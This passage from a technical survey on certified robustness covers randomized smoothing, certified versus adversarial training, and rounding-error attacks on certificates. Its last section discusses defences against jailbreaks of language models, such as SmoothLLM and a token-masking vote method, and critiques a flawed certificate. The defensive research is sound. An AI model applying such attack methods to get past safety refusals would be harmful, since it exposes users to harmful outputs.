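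### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network usually does badly on noisy images. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, hundreds of times the radii that smoothing certifies. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with the noise used for smoothing added, and reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

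The next step was to attack the smoothed classifier during training. Salman and colleagues' method, SmoothAdv, uses projected gradient descent to look for the point x′ within a budget ε that maximises

−log E[F_y(x′ + η)],

where F_y is the base network's probability for the correct class and E is the average over the noise η. They estimate the average with one to eight noisy copies, then train the base network on noisy copies of the point they find.

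SmoothAdv has to average the probabilities over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.98 on one noisy copy and 0.02 on another. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, while the average of the two separate losses is 1.97, almost all of it from the second copy. An attack on the average loss therefore searches for points where the base network fails badly on some copies, whereas SmoothAdv lowers the average probability, which determines the smoothed prediction. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacking the average loss and found it ineffective. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network also gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

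Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius itself into the loss. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so they replace each vote with the network's class probabilities, averaged over 16 noisy copies on the smaller datasets. Write z_y for the average probability of the correct class and z_r for that of its closest rival. The loss is

−log z_y + (λσ/2) max{0, γ − (Φ⁻¹(z_y) − Φ⁻¹(z_r))},

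with the second term only for images that the averaged network classifies correctly. Apart from the factor σ/2, the difference inside the brackets is the radius in the theorem. With γ = 8 and σ = 0.25, the term keeps pushing until the radius reaches 1. The cut-off also keeps training stable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows from 2.5 at a probability of 0.5 to about 300 at 0.999.

Of the three methods, MACER comes closest to training on the bound, but it only estimates the radius during training, using 16 noisy copies of each input. The certificates are computed after training from the usual 100,000 samples. MACER doesn't need an attack during training, and on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 it trained in 118 hours, compared with 193 for SmoothAdv and 54 for training with noise alone.

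Zhai and colleagues judged success mainly by the average certified radius, with misclassified images given a radius of zero. By that measure MACER beat SmoothAdv at every noise level, though often by less than 3%. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on a tenth of them, and each of those has a certified radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 3 its average is 1.14, well above MACER's best of 0.79.

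Sun and colleagues also found that existing training methods raise the average certified radius while making the classifier less robust on hard images. They set a record average on CIFAR-10 with a method that discards hard images during training. MACER's radius term may encourage the same loss of robustness on hard images, since it excludes all images the network misclassifies. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is a safer basis for comparison, and MACER and SmoothAdv were close by that measure. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER certified 59% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 43% at 0.75, while SmoothAdv certified 57% and 47%.

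### A denoiser instead of special training

The theorem still applies if the base classifier removes the noise before classifying the image. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), the base classifier is a pretrained diffusion model followed by an ordinary image classifier. Diffusion models are very good denoisers because they generate images by starting from noise and removing it in stages.

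A diffusion model takes as input a noisy image of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a depends on the stage. Carlini and colleagues choose the stage at which (1 − a)/a = σ², scale the noisy input by √a, and use the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. The usual many-step process adds fresh noise at each stage and tends to introduce false details, which can change the image's class.

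The table gives clean and certified accuracy. Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so the entries in a row may come from different classifiers.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise | 67% / 49% | 57% / 37% | 44% / 12% | 75% / 43% | 66% / 22% |
| SmoothAdv | 65% / 56% | 54% / 43% | 40% / 20% | 76% / 58% | 57% / 38% |
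| MACER | 68% / 57% | 64% / 43% | 48% / 14% | 81% / 59% | 66% / 38% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no further training | 83% / 71% | 77% / 54% | 60% / 13% | 88% / 63% | 77% / 32% |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on worst-case noise (2025) | 79% / 74% | 79% / 64% | 68% / 29% | 75% / 63% | 75% / 47% |

At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, two models that nobody had trained for certification beat the best specially trained classifier by 14 points in certified accuracy. Part of the gain comes from much larger models and extra training data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues isolated the effect of the data. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 0.5 was 55.7%, below MACER. Training that classifier further on denoised images raised the figure to 63.8%, so good results required some training for the task but not extra data.

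At large radii the untrained combination did worse than SmoothAdv, because with heavy noise even a single denoising step can produce an image of the wrong object. *DiffSmooth* (2023) addressed this by putting a diffusion model in front of classifiers already trained for smoothing.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The last row of the table comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They use adversarial training to make the classifier robust to these errors. They draw random noise, change it by a gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and train the classifier on the result.

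Their ImageNet figures are the highest here, but they come from only 100 test images, so the standard error at 64% is nearly 5 points. Training on ordinary random noise gave 59% in the same setup, a difference of five images. The CIFAR-10 results use 500 images and are more convincing at large radii. At a radius of 0.25, the method certified 69.6%, well below the 79.3% Carlini and colleagues had reached with a larger fine-tuned classifier and extra data.

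Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to both denoise and classify images. It first learns to give similar internal representations to versions of the same image with slightly different amounts of noise, and then learns the class labels. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method on average across radii, with about 1/85 of the computation.

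At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt, which has a deterministic certificate, certifies 22.4% with 41.0% clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues used smoothing to certify 54.3% of 1,000 images with 77.1% clean accuracy, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' 64% would widen the lead. The smoothed classifiers also benefited from pretraining on other data, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

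On CIFAR-10 the two literatures report different radii, but an image certified at one radius is certified at every smaller one. The fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, which gives these limits:

| Radius | Smoothing | LipNeXt, with generated data |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | at least 79.3% | 81.7% |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 65.5% to 79.3% | 68.6% |
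| 108/255 (0.42) | at least 65.5% | 55.8% |

Smoothing is clearly ahead at the largest of these radii. At the smallest they may be about equal, and LipNeXt needs no sampling.

### Noise against accuracy

A larger σ raises the maximum radius but hides more of the image. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show the price:

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
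| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

A user has to choose one noise level for all inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead lets the noise level depend on the input, and proves that the certificate remains valid if the level is constant throughout the certified region. The method performs well at both small and large radii and requires modest extra computation.

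Noise can also destroy robustness that the base classifier already has. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that, for some shapes of decision region, the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the dimension grows. Suppose a network gives the right answer everywhere inside a ball of radius 10 around a CIFAR-10 image and nowhere outside it. Noise in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55σ, so σ must stay below about 0.18 for most noisy copies to land inside the ball. With 100,000 samples, no choice of σ certifies a radius above about 0.66. At the best σ, the smoothed classifier would keep its answer up to a distance of about 3, but the vote share alone is not enough to prove this.

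### Certificates for ℓ∞ changes

With Gaussian noise, the changes to the input for which the vote shares guarantee the same prediction form exactly an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ certificate at ε therefore needs an ℓ2 radius of ε√d in d dimensions. √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

This matters less at small budgets. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 is enough to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, so Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy of 65.5% at radius 0.5 implies at least 65.5% at 2/255, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The best networks trained on mixtures of bounds and attacks have about 64.5% certified accuracy at this budget and 80% clean accuracy, though they are much smaller, use no extra data and have deterministic certificates.

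A perturbation of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. SmoothAdv reached a certified accuracy of 24% at radius 1.75, compared with about 35% for networks trained on interval bounds. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the tables above, and a noise level of at least 1.6.

Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution partly compensates, because larger images can tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels cuts the noise level to a quarter. Quadrupling the resolution in each direction also quadruples √d, so extra pixels alone need not weaken the ℓ∞ certificate.

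### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 validation images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, which helps to explain why most ImageNet results cover 1,000 images or fewer. Denoisers add to the computing time. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies of an image per second, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes two minutes. According to Lei and colleagues, a method that denoises in many steps and takes several votes per copy needs 52 minutes for one ImageNet image, even with only 10,000 copies.

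Predicting a class takes much less computation than proving a radius for each new input. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and was 65% accurate.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula for how the noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast. The certificate is valid only if it allows for the approximation error. *RRISE* is designed to predict the radius from the input, which would avoid thousands of forward passes for each new image. As with CLEVER, the prediction is a lower bound only if there is also a limit on how much it can overestimate the radius.

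## How networks trained on bounds compare with adversarially trained ones

Certified accuracy cannot show which kind of training makes a network harder to fool. Verifiers can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks, so these networks score near zero whether or not they are robust. A fairer test is to run the same strong attack on both kinds of network. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) noticed that the most prominent papers on certified training had left out this comparison, and made it systematically in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*.

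### Four relaxations against adversarial training

They trained networks on Wong and Kolter's bounds, CROWN-IBP, IBP, and IBP with Shi and colleagues' improvements, and trained the same architectures on ten-step attacks for comparison. They used a plain convolutional network for MNIST, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network for TinyImageNet, and attacked all of them with the version of AutoAttack that takes the most computation. The table gives accuracy under attack for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

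| Dataset, norm and ε | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter | CROWN-IBP | IBP | IBP, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 90.9% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.4 | 67.9% | 19.4% | 88.0% | 85.3% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 0.75 | 96.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 52.4% |
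| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4% | 39.1% | 36.0% | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.7% | 29.2% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 15.1% |

Adversarially trained networks usually had the highest accuracy under attack and always had the highest clean accuracy. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2/255 for ℓ∞ changes and 36/255 for ℓ2 changes, networks trained with the best relaxation were up to 25 points less accurate on clean images and up to 15 points less accurate under attack. Both gaps were larger for ℓ2 changes, and they grew to about 40 and 24 points at an ℓ2 budget of 72/255. On TinyImageNet, where Wong and Kolter's method takes too much computation to run, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points.

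The main exception is MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, where the improved version of IBP beat adversarial training at every budget, by 0.4 points at a budget of 0.1 and by 21.7 points at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two of the interval-based methods were also slightly more accurate under attack, but their clean accuracy was about 46%, compared with 76% for adversarial training.

Tighter relaxations did better for ℓ2 changes and for small ℓ∞ changes, although training with loose intervals usually gives the best networks. Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the tightest of the four according to De Bartolomeis and colleagues, gave the best certified training result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 4/255, the improved IBP did better.

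The ℓ2 results for the interval methods may be too pessimistic. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used published training settings, and interval training had mostly been developed for ℓ∞ changes. At an ℓ2 budget of 72/255, two of the three interval-based methods ended with 10% accuracy on ten classes, which suggests that training failed. The ℓ2 results also do not extend to networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 71.2% at 36/255, while the adversarially trained network kept 70.2% under attack, so LipNeXt is provably more robust on the test images, though it is also much larger.

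### Unstable neurons as an explanation

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable neurons. Relaxations lose precision at these neurons, so if a network has many of them, the relaxed set of outputs extends far beyond the real one. If that set crosses the ideal decision boundary, the loss penalises the network for errors that no allowed change to the input could cause.

They tested the idea by varying the difficulty of the problem. One of their datasets has two classes of points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions. A two-dimensional version shows why this task can require many unstable neurons. If the classes lie on circles of radius 1 and 2, the decision boundary of a ReLU network must be roughly a polygon between them, because it consists of straight pieces, and it must stay at least ε from both circles. A regular polygon needs 4 sides for ε = 0.1, 7 for ε = 0.4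 and 14 for ε = 0.48. Moving the circles closer together also increases the number of sides needed. More sides require more neurons that switch on or off near the data.

On the spheres, the gap between adversarial training and Wong and Kolter's method grew steadily with the budget. It also grew as the spheres moved closer together, to 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 under attack. On CIFAR-10, the gap also grew with the ℓ2 budget, but researchers can't change the distance between classes in a real dataset to test its effect.

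The shape of the threat model also mattered. The adversary could move an input by up to ε along any one of k random orthogonal directions. A larger k makes it more likely that one of these directions points roughly towards the nearest part of the decision boundary, even though ε stays the same. Searching along each line finds the worst change exactly, so these results do not depend on the strength of an attack. With the largest k, the gaps on the spheres were 25 points on clean inputs and 45 points under attack, and those on CIFAR-10 were 15 and 5 points.

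The number of unstable neurons during training rose with the budget, the closeness of the classes and k. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, because no experiment can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else about a network fixed.

All these tests used Wong and Kolter's relaxation, but the results for interval training look different. Against ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, the best of the four relaxations was 4.9 points behind adversarial training at 2/255, 7.9 points behind at 4/255 and 2.5 points ahead at 8/255. On MNIST, the improved IBP's lead grew with the budget. Interval training also leaves very few unstable neurons (1.2% in the network Müller and colleagues examined), so its loss of clean accuracy seems to come more from the weight restrictions that remove unstable neurons than from the unstable neurons that remain.

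### Newer methods under attack

De Bartolomeis and colleagues did not test the objectives that mix bounds with attacks. Mao and colleagues tested them in CTBench, without extra training data. Their adversarial baselines were ordinary training on projected gradient descent attacks and EDAC, a more recent variant. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and its last column shows the certified training method that did best under attack.

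| Dataset and ε | Ordinary adversarial training | EDAC | Best certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% / 99.0% | 99.6% / 99.0% | 99.2% / 98.6% (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% / 93.8% | 99.5% / 95.0% | 98.6% / 94.7% (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% / 72.4% | 89.2% / 72.4% | 78.8% / 67.7% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.7% / 35.9% | 79.0% / 42.5% | 52.7% / 36.1% (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% / 33.2% | 46.8% / 33.2% | 36.0% / 28.5% (MTL-IBP) |

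At the larger budgets, certified training did slightly better under attack than ordinary adversarial training but worse than EDAC. At the small budgets on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, it was nearly 5 points behind both. Mao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, and the certified ones with projected gradient descent plus a verifier's search for counterexamples. They consider the second attack slightly stronger against certified networks, so the true gaps may be a little smaller.

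Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher narrows the gap at small budgets. De Palma ran AutoAttack on CC-Dist students and their teachers, and the table gives their clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% / 73.3% | 81.6% / 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% / 41.6% | 55.1% / 36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% / 34.2% | 43.8% / 32.3% |
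| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.3% / 25.3% | 28.2% / 17.9% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the student lost only 2 to 3 points of accuracy under attack relative to its teacher. On ImageNet it lost 7.5 points, about 30% of the teacher's accuracy under attack. The students of AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, lost 4.0 points at 2/255 and 5.3 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at 0.3, the student beat its teacher by 0.8 points. The gap has therefore narrowed since 2023, but certified training still trails adversarial training on colour images, and it loses more clean accuracy than accuracy under attack.

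In a few cases, certified accuracy proves that a network trained on bounds is more robust than an adversarially trained one. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues' TAPS network has a certified accuracy of 93.95%, while the network from ordinary adversarial training had 93.83% accuracy under attack. Since the first figure is a lower bound and the second an upper bound, the TAPS network is more robust on this test set, though the gap between the figures is only 12 images in 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% likewise exceeds the 35.9% that ordinary adversarial training achieved under attack. EDAC's 42.5% is higher still, but it is an upper bound, so it does not prove that EDAC's network is more robust than SortNet.

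### The best results on CIFAR-10

The highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 74%, achieved by adversarial training on a much larger scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a wide residual network on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues still listed this as the best empirical result in October 2026. At the same perturbation size, the best certified accuracy from a deterministic method is SortNet's 40.4%, and the best for a ReLU network is AD-CERT's 35.8%.

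The first network's adversarial accuracy is at most 74%, and SortNet's is at least 40%, so the difference between these figures does not measure how much more robust one network is. For SortNet to be more robust with an adversarial accuracy of exactly 40%, the attacks must have missed a successful change on nearly half of the images that the first network still classified correctly under attack.

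Weak attacks do sometimes miss adversarial examples on that scale. In *catastrophic overfitting*, a network trained on single-step attacks keeps its clean accuracy but loses its robustness to stronger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks with this problem had 85% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Another training method in the same paper gave 51% accuracy against 50 steps of projected gradient descent, but only 42% against AutoAttack.

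An error that large seems unlikely for the 74% network. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and for networks trained in this way, the accuracy it measures is typically only about one point below that measured by a 40-step gradient attack. The adversarially trained network is probably much more robust, though no proof rules out a better attack.

The main argument for certificates is that a certified accuracy does not fall when attacks improve, as long as the proof and the code are correct. A new attack can only lower a network's accuracy under attack, and the defender may not know the best attack an adversary has. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks until someone develops a stronger attack or tunes an old one better.

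Much of the 34-point difference also seems to come from data and scale. Without extra data, the seven-layer EDAC network had 42.5% accuracy under attack, only two points above SortNet's certified accuracy. Generated images also raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy against ℓ2 changes by 6 to 12 points. But SortNet and AD-CERT have clean accuracies of only about 54%, and accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. To reach 74% under attack, certified training would have to recover about 20 points of clean accuracy.

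Scaling up will not solve the problem for adversarial training either. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million training images. The laws predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available at the time.

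In a small study, they also showed attacked images to people and found that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to the participants. If this estimate is right, some of the errors counted against a network at 8/255 are reasonable answers. The same problem affects certified accuracy. A proof that the network answers "horse" throughout the neighbourhood of such an image would count as a success, although the answer is wrong for part of the neighbourhood.

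### Other changes and other inputs

A guarantee for one norm may cover very little in another. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 implies an ℓ2 certificate at only 8/255, because an ℓ2 adversary can concentrate the whole perturbation on a single colour value. That is less than a quarter of 36/255, the smallest ℓ2 radius in the usual tests of Lipschitz networks.

Only experiments can show how networks handle changes that can't be described as small in some norm. Mao and colleagues tested networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test images. The networks had not seen these corruptions in training. Certified training generally improved accuracy over ordinary training, but the results varied greatly between corruptions. For example, it improved accuracy on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on images with a stripe across them. Both did worse than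 ordinary training when the brightness changed. Training with a larger budget made little difference in most cases, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted images. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

Robustness to small changes transfers to some corruptions but not to others. On the corruptions where certified training failed, adversarial training usually did no better than ordinary training. Mao and colleagues therefore suspect that these corruptions conflict with robustness to small changes, however a network acquires it.

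Certified accuracy also depends on which inputs a network receives. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified MNIST networks could certify each of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. All six certified 9,180 images, and there were 452 that none of them could certify. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and close to zero. The networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so a user whose inputs resemble those images would get far fewer certificates than they would expect from the test result, and switching to another certified network would not help much.

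### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Rounding can make the program that computes the certificate return the wrong radius. It can also make the deployed network behave differently from the ideal one in the proof.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, deliberately exploited rounding errors. A linear classifier's certified radius is exact, so the margin is zero at the edge of that radius, and a tiny rounding error there can change the decision. They searched the nearby floating-point numbers for a point whose computed distance was within the radius but which was classified differently. The search succeeded in more than 50% of cases for random linear classifiers, in up to 23% for a linear classifier trained on MNIST, and in up to 15% for a neural network. Success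 rates fell but stayed above zero when they computed the size of the change in a way that favours the defender.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines certificates at a fixed budget and reports that false ones are rare for normally trained networks that use 32-bit numbers, so these rates do not mean that 15% of a published certified accuracy is false. At a fixed budget, a certificate can fail only if the rounding errors in two margins, one at the original input and one at the changed input, add up to more than the amount by which the input passed the check plus the slack in the Lipschitz bound. If each rounding error is at most 0.00001 and inputs pass the check by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, at most one certified input in 50,000 is at risk. An attack at the edge of each input's own radius, by contrast, reduces the amount by which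 the input passes to zero, which leaves only the slack in the Lipschitz bound to offset rounding errors.

A loose bound gives some protection against rounding errors. Complete verifiers lack this protection because their analysis is exact, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) is an early paper on attacks that exploit their false certificates. Networks that run in bfloat16, as LipNeXt does in training, have much larger rounding errors, so the reassuring result for 32-bit networks may not apply to them.

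To account for rounding error, Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the computed interval always contains the true value. This makes the certificate's calculation sound, but it does not by itself cover rounding in the deployed network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* states that its certificates, most of them rechecked with outward rounding, apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to a 32-bit version that someone might deploy.

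### Language models

Networks trained on relaxations are mostly small. The comparisons above use seven-layer networks or modest residual networks, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues left out full-size ImageNet because relaxation-based training does not scale to it. Large language models are bigger and rely on attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. Their inputs are sequences of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so a perturbation with a small norm is not a natural way to describe an attack. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have trained a large language model on a sound bound on its worst-case loss.

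Researchers have trained small sequence models on interval bounds. The work on unbounded contexts covers two-layer models that read text one token at a time and store what they have read in a list of numbers, the state. In some architectures, including Mamba, each number h in the state changes according to

h ← a h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on recent tokens. Multiplying by a number in this range never widens an interval, so errors from early tokens fade instead of growing. Given the intervals for a and u at each step, the recurrence itself adds no further looseness, however long the text is. Other architectures do not have this property. For one small LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, the interval on the state grows to a width of at least 0.94 however small the perturbation is, although the true effect of the perturbation stays small.

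The models classify a document that follows a passage of other text, and the certificate covers any number of repetitions of that passage, each with its own perturbations. On one task, small minGRU models trained on this bound kept over 80% clean accuracy in every run, while Mamba models fell below 78% in two of three runs.

Keeping a transformer's Lipschitz bound small greatly reduces its accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10. Its accuracy on internet text was 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that large, the certified radius is practically zero, although the model's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller.

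Work on full-size language models has mostly used versions of randomised smoothing to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers that it would normally refuse to give. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the model's responses. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), it provided the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, but the certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. The 2025 paper replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack fails with high probability. Both guarantees apply only to attacks that satisfy their assumptions, so neither is a lower bound against every attack.

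Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, come closest to certified training for a large model. Their method leaves the system's fixed instructions intact but shows the model only a random k of the N tokens in the user's message. It repeats this many times and takes a vote on whether to refuse. Since ordinary language models do badly when much of a message is missing, they fine-tuned Llama-3 to give the correct safety label on messages with randomly hidden tokens. This is the counterpart of training an image classifier on noisy images. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters.

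The certificate itself is less convincing. Suppose an adversary replaces r of the N tokens. A random selection of k tokens misses all the replaced ones with probability

P₀ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The adversary cannot affect the votes from these selections but might reverse all the others, a share of 1 − P₀. If the winning answer has a share p of the votes, it is certain to keep a majority only if

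p − (1 − P₀) > 1/2.

Cheng and colleagues give a different condition. With two possible answers, it simplifies to p > 1 − P₀, which guarantees only that the winning answer keeps some of its votes, not that it keeps a majority. For a message of 100 tokens with 10 kept and a unanimous vote, the correct condition certifies up to 6 replaced tokens, while the published condition would certify 90.

The fall in attack success to 1.2% does not depend on this condition, so it is still good evidence of robustness to the attacks tested. A corrected certificate would be sound, apart from a small chance of error from sampling the votes, but it would apply only to changes of a few tokens, not to a rewrite of the whole message.
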